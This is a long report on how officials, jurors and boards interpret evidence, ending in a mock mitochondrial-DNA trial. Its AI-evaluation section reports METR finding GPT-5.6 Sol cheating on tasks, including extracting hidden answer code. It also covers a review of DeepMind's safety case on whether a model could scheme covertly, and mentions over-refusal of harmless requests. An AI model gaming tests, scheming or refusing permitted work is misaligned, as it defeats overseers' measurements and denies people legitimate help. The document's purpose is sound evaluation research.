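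Participants gave more weight to results that were better than they expected than to results that were worse. They also seemed to pay too little attention to confidence intervals, though this finding is less certain because it was statistically significant in only one of three analyses. The answers were also noisy. The value of *k*, which measures how far a participant moved toward the new evidence, should be between 0 and 1, but only 55% of the estimates were. The other participants moved away from the new evidence or went past it, and some had probably misunderstood the task.

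Vivalt and Coville estimate that after seeing six studies, a typical participant would expect an effect of 4.5 points, while someone following Bayes' rule would expect 4.1. The participant would also be too confident, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. The overconfidence is the larger problem, since an error of 0.4 points would rarely change a decision.

Participants did respond to confidence intervals when they had money to allocate. In another part of the survey, 308 people divided funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide intervals for cash transfers gave them 8.4 percentage points less of the money and gave further research 5.7 points more. Officials may understand that a wide interval is a reason for caution without knowing how far it should change their estimate.

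In the experiment, the policymakers appeared no more biased than the researchers, but they started with higher expectations and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes. Asking committee members beforehand what they expect and how sure they are could help an adviser predict how they will react to a result.

Vivalt and Coville also found that people took more account of precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. Switching to sample sizes is easy, but a sample size doesn't show how much the data vary, and a large study can still be badly biased. Reporting both sample sizes and confidence intervals would be safer.

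### How large an effect is

Toma and Bell (2022) studied whether US officials value a programme more when it does more good, in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*. They recruited 191 federal employees from 22 agencies who worked with evidence about government programmes. Each employee read descriptions of six hypothetical programmes and chose the highest cost at which they would support funding each one. The descriptions varied in how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed the outcome that mattered or only an earlier step towards it.

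Economists use elasticity to describe how much the value officials place on a programme changes with its impact. With an elasticity of 1, officials would value a programme ten times as much if it had ten times the impact. Their elasticity was 0.33, so they valued it only about twice as much.

Toma and Bell tried two aids. One showed two versions of a programme side by side, and the other was a calculator for the yearly cost per person helped. The last column of the table converts each elasticity into the effect of a tenfold increase in impact.

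| | Elasticity | Rise in value when impact rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| General public, no aid | 0.21 | 1.6 times |
| Officials, no aid | 0.33 | 2.1 times |
| Officials, with the calculator | 0.53 | 3.4 times |
| Officials, with programmes side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times |

An elasticity below 1 may be reasonable, because an agency has a limited budget and an official may see some value in launching a programme however many people it reaches. But the calculator used only figures already in the description, so it should have made little difference to officials who had fully taken them in. The side-by-side result is slightly harder to interpret, because people who see two descriptions that differ in one feature can guess what the researchers want them to notice.

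According to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, the aids worked by lowering officials' valuations of low-impact programmes, and they did not improve later decisions made without them. A committee would therefore need to see the comparison each time it made a decision. Only 13% of the officials whom Toma and Bell invited completed the survey. Those who did may have been unusually interested in evidence, so other officials could be even less sensitive to impact.

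### Which studies officials trust

Researchers can also find out what officials look for in a study by asking them to choose between programmes whose evidence differs at random. *What policymakers want* (2026), for example, varies the sample size, the type of study and the cost. The choices show how much each feature matters to officials without relying on them to explain their reasoning.

Officials seem to value large studies. In experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021, *How Research Affects Policy*) found that mayors would pay to learn evaluation results, valued results from larger samples more, and changed their beliefs when they heard the findings. Nakajima (2021) found that US state and local education officials also preferred larger studies, as well as studies from places like their own.

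However, those education officials had no preference between experiments and observational studies, which compare people who happened to receive a programme with people who did not. Suppose 10,000 pupils sign up for tutoring and do better than their classmates. They may have been more motivated to begin with, and adding another 10,000 volunteers would not remove that problem. A trial that assigned 500 pupils to tutoring by lot could be much more informative, but officials who judge studies mainly by size would trust the larger study.

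Local advice also strongly influences policymakers. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, found that policymakers would accept a programme with an estimated effect on enrolment 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it, and 6.4 points smaller if the evaluation evidence came from their own country. Some preference for local evidence is reasonable, because a programme that works in one country may fail in another. But 5.4 points is more than the whole effect of most programmes, so an expert's recommendation could outweigh good evidence that a programme does very little. The Brazilian mayors, by contrast, did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

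### What "likely" means

Official reports often express probabilities in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" as at least 90%, and "very unlikely" as at most 10%.

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested how people in 24 countries understood these terms in sentences from IPCC reports. They reported in a 2014 paper in *Nature Climate Change* that people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A reader might take "very likely" to mean 70%, for instance, when the scientists meant at least 90%. Putting the numerical range next to the term in each sentence brought people's interpretations closer to the official meanings and helped them tell the terms apart.

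Some of the pull towards 50% may come from careless answers, since a careless answer for a term that means 90% to 100% can only miss the range by being too low. But carelessness would not explain why adding the numbers helped, unless the numbers also made people pay more attention. The participants were members of the public, so officials who use the IPCC's scale regularly may do better. A committee that sees such terms only occasionally has less reason to assume that its members agree on what the terms mean.

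### A committee that asks before it votes

All of these experiments tested people who read evidence alone or in pairs. The advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, question the people who produced the evidence. When the FDA wants outside advice on a drug, committee members first read briefing documents. At the meeting, the company presents its results and FDA staff present their own analysis. Members question both, hear from the public, and discuss questions the agency has set. They then usually vote, but the FDA does not have to follow their advice.

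FDA staff can analyse the trial data themselves and point out weaknesses that the company leaves out of its presentation. This check is weaker if the staff and the company agree too readily, and the committee must then rely heavily on its members' own expertise.

In November 2020, a committee advising the FDA considered aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. One of two nearly identical trials had succeeded and the other had failed. The FDA's clinical review was favourable, but one of the agency's statisticians disagreed. When the FDA asked whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA still approved the drug the following June, relying on its effect on plaques in the brain.

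Several members had asked critical questions at the meeting, but the questioning may not have changed anyone's vote. They had read the briefing documents beforehand and may have arrived unconvinced. FDA committees vote only after the discussion, so the voting record cannot show who changed their mind or why. Comparing the final vote with a private vote taken before the questions would show how many members changed their minds, but the FDA would still need a way to judge whether those changes were for the better.

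The order of voting may matter too. Members used to vote one after another, but the FDA switched to simultaneous votes, partly out of concern that later voters were following earlier ones. Simultaneous voting prevents that, but members still hear one another's opinions during the discussion. These committees consist largely of doctors, statisticians and other specialists, so even clear evidence that questions helped them would not mean that a lay board could do as well.

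### How officials differ from jurors

Officials and jurors both respond too weakly to large differences in numbers. Jurors in one experiment barely distinguished between likelihood ratios of 10 and 100,000, and US officials only doubled their valuation of a programme when its impact rose tenfold. Both groups also read evidence more accurately when they like the conclusion it supports. Experience with reports does not seem to prevent this bias in officials, although economics graduates among the development staff read both versions of the table more accurately.

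Political commitment is harder to deal with in officials than in jurors, because a court can dismiss a juror who has already taken a public position on the case, while voters often elect a councillor for having taken one. It might help to show councillors the figures before telling them which provider is public, since the Danish councillors' views did not affect their answers when the schools were called A and B. This only works if councillors can't guess which provider is which, and someone else has to prepare the table.

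Unlike jurors, officials can also compare several programmes at once, ask their staff to recalculate a figure, or pay for another study when the results are too imprecise. A jury normally has to reach a verdict on the evidence the parties have chosen to present. Waiting for another study can do harm, however, if people are already using the product, and officials who dislike a result can always ask for more research.

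## What an AI evaluation result asks of its reader

A score on an AI test has no single definition, unlike a random match probability, which an expert can define in a sentence. "The model scored 63%" could come from an easy test or a hard one, run with or without extra tools and marked strictly or generously. Officials who are good with percentages can still misread the score if they don't know which choices the testers made.

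### From the claim to the world

Suppose a developer tells its board that a new model is safe to release because it refused dangerous biology requests in all 500 test runs. The directors should first examine the claim, because "safe to release" covers far more than refusing certain requests. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University guide for policymakers, recommends asking what the developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. The guide distinguishes a criterion, which testers can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from a construct, which they cannot, such as intelligence. The developer measured a criterion, refusal of requests, and still needs to argue that the result supports its claim about safety, which is a construct.

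The 500 runs might use 500 different requests, or ten requests repeated 50 times each. The testers may have written the requests from scratch or taken them from a public list that the model saw during training.

The set-up matters as much. A model runs inside a harness, the software that passes it instructions, gives it tools and controls what it remembers. Testers also choose how to word the prompts and whether to leave the developer's safety filters on. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI tests independently, warns that choices like these arise at every stage and make any two scores hard to compare. Testing with little effort also makes a model look safer. Testers who ask a model once for something dangerous will report more refusals than testers who spend a week trying to persuade it, and in a test of what a model can do, lack of effort makes it look weaker than it is.

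A person or program also has to decide what counts as a refusal, since a model might decline and then supply half of the answer. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety tests, finds that scores with the same familiar name often have incompatible definitions, use different kinds of judge and combine results in different ways. Two models with a "refusal rate" of 98% may therefore have behaved quite differently.

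Even a perfect score leaves uncertainty about how often a model fails. If the 500 requests were a random sample of what users will ask, a model that fails 0.6% of the time would still get a perfect score about once in every 20 such tests. Over a million requests, that model would fail about 6,000 times. If the testers instead repeated ten requests 50 times each, and the model treats the same request the same way every time, the board has only ten separate results. A model that fails on 26% of requests would then get a perfect score about once in every 20 tests.

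The last step is to infer how the model will behave outside the test, and the score alone isn't enough for that. Users will phrase requests in ways the testers never thought of, spread them over several conversations, or connect the model to other software. The board needs separate reasons to think that the test resembles real use.

### Five types of validity

Validity is how far the evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score. The same score can be good evidence for a modest claim but poor evidence for an ambitious one. Salaudeen and colleagues identify five types of validity that matter for AI. The right-hand column applies each type to the invented biology test.

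| Type | What to ask | How the biology test might fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | The testers left out requests about toxins |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with an established standard? | Models that pass still give dangerous answers to specialist testers |
| Construct | Does the test measure what it is meant to measure? | The model refuses anything that mentions a virus, harmless or not |
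| External | Would the result hold in other settings? | The model gives way after a long conversation |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Developers chase refusals, and nursing students can't get help with coursework |

Salaudeen and colleagues use a test called GPQA as an example. It has 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts with doctorates get only 65% right. They find that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those subjects. The claim that it can answer specialist questions across the sciences needs more evidence, because the test leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. The claim that it can reason at graduate level in general is largely unsupported. To support that claim, a developer would have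 to show, for example, that models with high GPQA scores also do well on logic puzzles or philosophical problems.

They describe their ratings as subjective, and two careful readers could easily put the same flaw under different headings. They also give no evidence that officials who follow the guide judge claims better than officials who don't. Their proposal for developers may be more useful, since it would leave the reader less to work out. Before a system goes into a critical setting such as a hospital, its developer would have to state which claims each test is meant to support, and why.

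### GPT-5.6 Sol and the 50% time horizon

One of the most quoted results in AI is the 50% time horizon, published by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do them and takes an average of the successful times. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates its success to the human time. The curve has this form:

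odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^*b*

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs for a task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds of success are 1 to 1, a 50% chance. If *h* were two hours and *b* were 1, the model should succeed on 80% of 30-minute tasks (odds of 4 to 1) and 20% of eight-hour tasks (odds of 1 to 4).

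The name is easy to misread in several ways. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours. It also does not cover every kind of two-hour task. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and operating a computer screen. At that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on screen work.

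The human times also come from people who are new to the task. Someone who already knows the code might take much less than two hours, so the horizon overstates how much of an experienced employee's work the model could do. The 50% is an average across tasks, so the model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who wants to hand over such tasks needs to know which group each one falls into, which she can't learn from the horizon.

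In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored these attempts.

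| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

For example, suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the testers drop the five tasks it cheated on. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the Sol result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when a person is barefoot and over 3,000 when the same person wears boots.

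None of the three ways to score an attempt that involved cheating is clearly right. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model the same credit for finding the answer key as for doing the work. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

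METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and all of them depend on how much of the cheating it caught. To get the two larger figures, 71 and 270 hours, METR also had to extend the curve into a range where it had no tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that none of its roughly 230 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR treats any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. The 11.3-hour figure is also uncertain. Its interval runs well past 16 hours, and in March METR found that other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%, which would reduce 11.3 hours to about 7.

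A committee that saw only one row of the table could reach very different conclusions depending on which row it saw. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-run trend in AI capabilities. That seems sensible, but it means a reader checking METR's conclusion has to look at evidence other than the time horizon.

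The reader also needs to know who approved the text. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Two scores for one model on one day

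The harness can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that a model has to work out without instructions. In September 2026 its makers tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, in two harnesses, and it scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models to keep Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations so that earlier work stayed available. The two best scores also come from different amounts of reasoning, but that explains almost none of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness. With reasoning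 set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness.

Someone comparing models from different companies should use 62.7%. Someone who wants to know what Astra can do for a customer or a criminal should probably look at 99.9%, because any developer can switch on the features used for that score. Neither score shows that Astra can do everything a person can. ARC Prize says it is not claiming this, and that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

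Many reports also misread the Astra result by comparing its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this comparison itself. The like-for-like figures were 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, still a very large improvement. There had been a warning weeks earlier, in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how retaining reasoning and compressing conversations raised Sol's own score.

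TNW also reports *Fortune*'s finding that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers, one of whom co-wrote the guide to validity, complained that OpenAI had not even stated how many items that test contained. With 1,000 items, a measured rate of 4.2% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 6%. With 100 items, the range is roughly 2% to 10%, and the difference between 4.2% and 2% could easily be due to chance.

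### Which results developers choose to show

A panel usually sees only some of the tests a developer has run. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks, or standard tests, that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one announcement. For most of the benchmarks, then, a reader would not have found a rival model's score in the rival's announcement.

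Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, depending on the story they were telling. Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices". Some of the variety in which benchmarks are highlighted is innocent, since a company that makes a coding model has little reason to advertise its scores on history questions. The study left out model cards, the longer technical documents that often accompany a release, so a panel that asks for them may see a fuller set of results.

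Knowing who paid for a test also helps a reader judge the result. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that OpenAI advertised its o3 model in 2024 with results on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. OpenAI had funded the test's creation, and it and the test's developer had agreed not to disclose this until the launch. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train the model on the test. A reader who knew this could have asked for an independent run, though none of it shows that the o3 score was wrong.

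### How readers cope

Most of the evidence on how people read these results consists of complaints from specialists. In METR's January note, a METR researcher says that many people overstate the precision of the time horizon. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the researcher has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The researcher adds that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes another METR employee, Sydney Von Arx, as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph" in many ways.

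Critics go further. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models' horizons lay between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to the unrealistic tasks and the small group of people who supplied the human times, and calls it worrying that experts accepted the graph so readily. The METR researcher replies that METR built the graph to show a trend. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, and errors that would ruin a comparison between two models barely affect a change of that size.

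These writers know the material well, but they don't say how common each mistake is or whether a committee member would make it after a proper briefing. Advice for people who present results has the same weakness. In the talk *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, Wei (2025), a fellow at the research institute RAND, tells evaluators to test capabilities that would prompt officials to act, to choose a method that balances cost against realism, and to present results with a concrete account of the risk and suggestions for policy. An official may well find a result easier to use when it comes with a recommendation, but may also find it harder to tell where the evidence stops and the evaluator's judgement starts.

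Another approach lets readers choose how much detail they want. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes a website that opens with a plain-language "nutrition label" for each model. Readers can then compare models, and after that look up the definitions, test scenarios and individual judgements behind the scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish every test item with the model's response, so that officials can see what a test really measures. Few directors would read 500 responses, but an assistant could read 20 and report anything odd. The drawback is that developers can then train later models on the published items.

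At least one group of test designers foresaw that readers might have trouble with the results. *AILuminate* (2025), which presents a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, lists ways the test could go wrong, including that users don't read the disclaimers and don't understand how the scores are displayed. Its possible remedies for the second problem are to study the display with likely users, or to restrict the display to "sophisticated persons" who can be assumed to understand it, a group that may not include a board or regulator.

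There seems to be no direct evidence on how well officials or lay panels understand evaluations of leading AI models. Two searches of arXiv, the online archive where much AI research first appears, found no experiment that tests this, though one may exist in a journal or on a website they did not cover. The nearest studies were *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which tested 316 people on explanations of an AI system's outputs, and *PatchLens* (2026), which gave non-experts a 13-question test on how language models work. According to *The Trust Paradox* (2026), evidence is limited even on how computer scientists use public rankings of AI models.

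Forecasts about panels therefore rest on the studies of jurors and officials, who often gave too little weight to how strong or precise a result was. A board might well treat "71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400" much like a plain "71 hours". This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

### How six specialists reviewed a safety case

Some evaluation results reach decision-makers as part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes how six outsiders reviewed one. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and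 AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total.

The reviewers worked from published documents, mainly DeepMind's paper, its general safety framework and the model's technical summary. Before the project began, DeepMind clarified what its main claim meant, and near the end it had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers had no other exchange with the company. They did not receive a hazard log, a description of the complete system, including its tools and memory, or an account of who would use it and under what supervision. If DeepMind had such documents, it had not published them.

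The team first read about safety cases and the method it planned to use. Each member then read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would just follow a colleague. Together, they spotted many of the problems that the later analysis developed in detail. Members with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more, which suggests that a lay panel would struggle to find them.

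Next they tried to work out what the document was for. Working separately, they came up with 14 possible purposes, from supporting a decision to deploy the model to heading off regulation. They never found out whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or published it only as research. The paper also did not define "severe harm", so the team drew on a New York law and British government guidance to define it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

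Much of the team's remaining work was building what it had not received. The team drew its own model of the system, brainstormed ways the system could cause harm, and developed four of them in detail. Two members each checked the logic of one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work. The team also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that DeepMind's evidence did not justify its conclusion.

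Two members weighed the test results using the reasoning behind a likelihood ratio. They used verbal grades rather than publishing numbers, because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They rated the results as "moderate" support for the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only "weak" support for the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they didn't find the grades directly useful.

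At the end, the team went back to its first list of doubts and found several significant ones that nobody had followed up. One was that DeepMind had asked whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to.

Barrett and colleagues think closer contact with DeepMind would have changed the review. They noticed gaps in the case almost at once, and could have rejected it early and asked for the missing documents before spending more time on it. They recommend several rounds of challenge and reply. Developers should state which decision the case supports, describe the system and its setting, identify the weakest parts of the argument, and say what evidence or changes would overturn it. Reviewers should get the prompts, tools and pass marks for each test, along with the reasons for those marks. Ideally they could also run tests themselves. If a developer has to keep something secret,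 it should say that the material exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

The paper's main recommendation for reviewers is to form a view alone before talking to colleagues or reading the developer's analysis. It also suggests that newcomers practise on a small safety case that another team has already reviewed, then compare their findings with that team's. A board committee could do both with little effort, even if it could never spare four person-months.

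Barrett and colleagues consider the review a success because it raised important concerns that affected how far anyone could rely on the safety case. But they deliberately set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's bias, and a team with that aim will find doubts about almost any argument. They also judged DeepMind's paper by the standard for a real deployment decision, which it may not have been meant to meet. One safety case is not enough to tell whether the method makes reviewers more discerning or only more sceptical.

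## Letting the panel ask its own questions

Jurors could question witnesses under the old common law, but the practice fell into disuse. Some American states began to revive it in the 1990s. Diamond, Rose and colleagues report in *Juror Questions During Trial* (2006) that a few states, including Arizona, required judges to tell jurors they could submit questions. Most states left the choice to the judge, and several banned the practice, usually only in criminal trials. Judges and lawyers surveyed that year said jurors were allowed to ask questions in 15% of recent state trials and 11% of federal ones.

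### How a juror questions a witness

In Arizona, the judge tells jurors at the start of the trial that they may write down questions without signing them. When the lawyers have finished with a witness, the judge asks whether the jurors have any questions. The judge discusses these with the lawyers, out of the jury's hearing, and decides which ones the rules of evidence allow. The judge then asks the witness those questions, and the lawyers may follow up on the answers.

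Judges sometimes reword jurors' questions. When one juror asked whether an injured woman had regained her stamina, the judge limited the question to what the witness had observed, so that the witness would not have to guess.

Judges also tell jurors that legal rules may bar a question, that this is no reflection on whoever asked it, and that jurors should not guess at the reason or the missing answer. *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension* (Dann, Hans and Kaye, 2004) reproduces the instructions of a Vermont judge who also asks jurors to use questions sparingly, to keep their opinions out of their questions, and to give a question no more or less weight because a juror asked it.

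Unsigned written questions should reduce embarrassment, since few people need to know who was confused. But a juror who is very confused may not be able to write down what they don't understand, and following up is awkward if the answer misses the point.

The procedure takes little time. Diamond and colleagues measured it in 50 civil trials in Arizona, and it added about 34 minutes to each, or 1.5 minutes for every hour of trial. Nearly half of that time went to discussions between the judge and the lawyers, which a committee outside court could mostly skip.

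### Field experiments in real trials

The psychologists Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod ran two of the leading experiments on juror questions. The first, published in 1988, covered 34 civil and 33 criminal trials in Wisconsin. The second, published in 1994, covered 75 civil and 85 criminal trials in 33 states. In the larger study, they randomly chose which trials would allow questions, so judges could not reserve the procedure for easy cases or attentive juries. Jurors asked at least one question in 51 of the 71 trials that allowed questions.

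Dann and colleagues report that in Wisconsin, jurors who could ask questions were more confident that they had enough information to decide, and the questions gave lawyers some useful feedback. Heuer and Penrod did not find good evidence that the questions uncovered important facts. In the national study, jurors who could ask questions felt somewhat better informed and said the questions helped clarify the evidence, but there was little sign that the questions alerted lawyers or judges to problems they had missed.

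These results mostly concern how well jurors felt they understood the case. Each jury heard a different case, so Heuer and Penrod could not give them all the same test and relied mainly on what participants told them. A juror may feel better informed because an answer cleared something up, or just because somebody offered to answer. A later study of 239 criminal trials in Colorado has the same limitation. Jurors who could submit questions were more likely to agree that they had enough information to reach a correct decision.

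### What jurors ask

The questions jurors ask are better evidence of what they are thinking. Nicole Mott analysed 2,271 questions from 164 trials, with a median of seven per trial. Jurors mostly wanted to clarify what a witness had said or find out what people in a particular profession normally do. Mott did not have recordings of the testimony or deliberations, so she could not see what had prompted a question or how jurors used the answer.

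Diamond and colleagues had both, because they worked from the recordings of 50 Arizona juries described earlier. Jurors submitted 829 questions, and judges allowed 632 of them (76%).

| Purpose of the question | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To check a claim against other evidence or a standard | 42% | Did a scan show the injury that the expert said she could feel? |
| To fill in a fact or definition | 28% | When did the witness move to that address? |
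| To understand a person's motives or character | 17% | Why did the employer not fire the employee earlier? |
| To learn about future recovery | 4% | How much time would the treatment take? |
| To learn about credentials or experience | 3% | How many similar cases has the doctor diagnosed? |
| Other, including insurance and the running of the lawsuit | 6% | What was the date of the deposition? |

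Diamond and colleagues call the largest group of questions "cross-checking". The jurors who asked them had heard a claim from someone with an interest in the case and wanted evidence that was harder to manipulate. One asked how a doctor had diagnosed migraine, other than by taking the patient's word. Another asked the weight of the machine that fell on the plaintiff. This is a sensible way to test a witness, since people are generally poor at telling from someone's manner whether they are lying.

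The questions were also mostly relevant. In the four injury trials where the only dispute was how much money to award, 88% of questions were about the harm the plaintiff had suffered. In trials where judges named the witnesses who mattered most to deciding who was liable, jurors asked those witnesses an average of 3.8 questions each, compared with 2.2 for other witnesses on that issue.

Experts received 257 of the 829 questions, and only 15 of these (5.8%) were about their credentials or experience. Most concerned the substance of the testimony. In a malpractice case, a juror asked what else could have caused the damage and why the expert thought those causes less likely. In a road accident case, a juror asked an engineer how he could be sure that a man had hit his shoulder without knowing the man's weight or sitting position.

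That looks encouraging after the older studies, in which jurors relied more on credentials as the science became harder, but it doesn't show that these jurors ignored credentials. Experts usually describe their qualifications at the start of their testimony, so a juror who was impressed by them had no need to ask. More than half of the experts received no questions. Everyone may have understood those experts, or the jurors who didn't may have kept quiet.

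Submitted questions cannot settle this, because they leave out the questions jurors had but never wrote down. In a 2024 study of 55 Australian trials, Horan found that jurors left many questions unasked.

### Objections to juror questions

Critics fear that jurors who ask questions will start arguing for one side. Diamond and colleagues looked for questions that seemed meant to prove a point, such as one asking a plaintiff why he had waited a day to see a doctor if the collision was so hard. They found 69, or 8.3% of all the questions. Thirty of the 50 trials had none, and one trial had ten, eight of them probably written by the same juror.

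Deciding whether a question is argumentative takes judgement, but two people who separately coded a sample agreed on 92% of the questions. Heuer and Penrod also concluded that jurors had not become advocates. Some jurors may have taken a side without revealing it in a question, but jurors form impressions as they listen whether or not they can ask questions.

A large number of questions to one witness may be a warning sign. In Arizona, 16 witnesses received more than ten questions each, and together they received about half of all the argumentative questions. In a federal pilot project, jurors asked about four questions a day in trials where judges thought the number was about right, compared with about ten a day in trials where judges thought it was too high.

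The Arizona cases were all civil, and the objection may be stronger in criminal trials. The prosecution has to prove its case, and a juror's question could help it by bringing out a fact it had forgotten to establish. The defence may prefer to leave that gap. In the Colorado study, 90% of prosecutors but only 30% of defence lawyers favoured juror questions. Fewer than a quarter of the judges and lawyers surveyed thought the questions had helped the prosecution meet its burden of proof, though that is only their impression.

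Another worry is that jurors will resent a judge's refusal to allow an answer to their question, or draw conclusions from it. Judges in Arizona did not allow answers to 197 questions, and on the recordings the jurors mostly took this calmly. They mentioned about 11% of these questions while deliberating, usually in passing. But a refusal does not stop jurors from thinking about the subject. They discussed insurance in 85% of the cases, even though the rules of evidence usually keep it out of a trial and judges blocked every question about it.

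Jurors might also give too much weight to the answers they asked for. During deliberations they mentioned about one question in nine, answered or not, so the questions did not dominate the discussion. This count probably understates their influence, because jurors can use an answer without saying where it came from. In one malpractice trial, a juror asked a good question, how soon paralysis appears after nerve damage, and an expert called by the defence replied that it is immediate. The jurors returned to this point three times without mentioning the question, concluded that the treatment had not caused the paralysis, and found for the defendant.

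### A mock trial about mitochondrial DNA

To find out whether asking questions improves comprehension, researchers need many juries to hear the same evidence and take the same test. Dann and colleagues did this with 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Wilmington, Delaware, but were not needed that day. The researchers divided them into 60 juries of eight. Each jury watched a 70-minute film of a robbery trial and then tried to reach a unanimous verdict.

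A masked man had robbed a bank, and police found a blue sweatshirt nearby with two hairs in the hood. The defendant owned a similar sweatshirt, had a scar like the one a teller had noticed on the robber, and had recently been showing off a roll of cash. The mitochondrial DNA in the hairs also matched his. People inherit this DNA only from their mothers, so everyone in the same maternal line normally shares it. Unrelated people can also have the same type by chance. A match is therefore much weaker evidence than a match of ordinary DNA from the cell nucleus.

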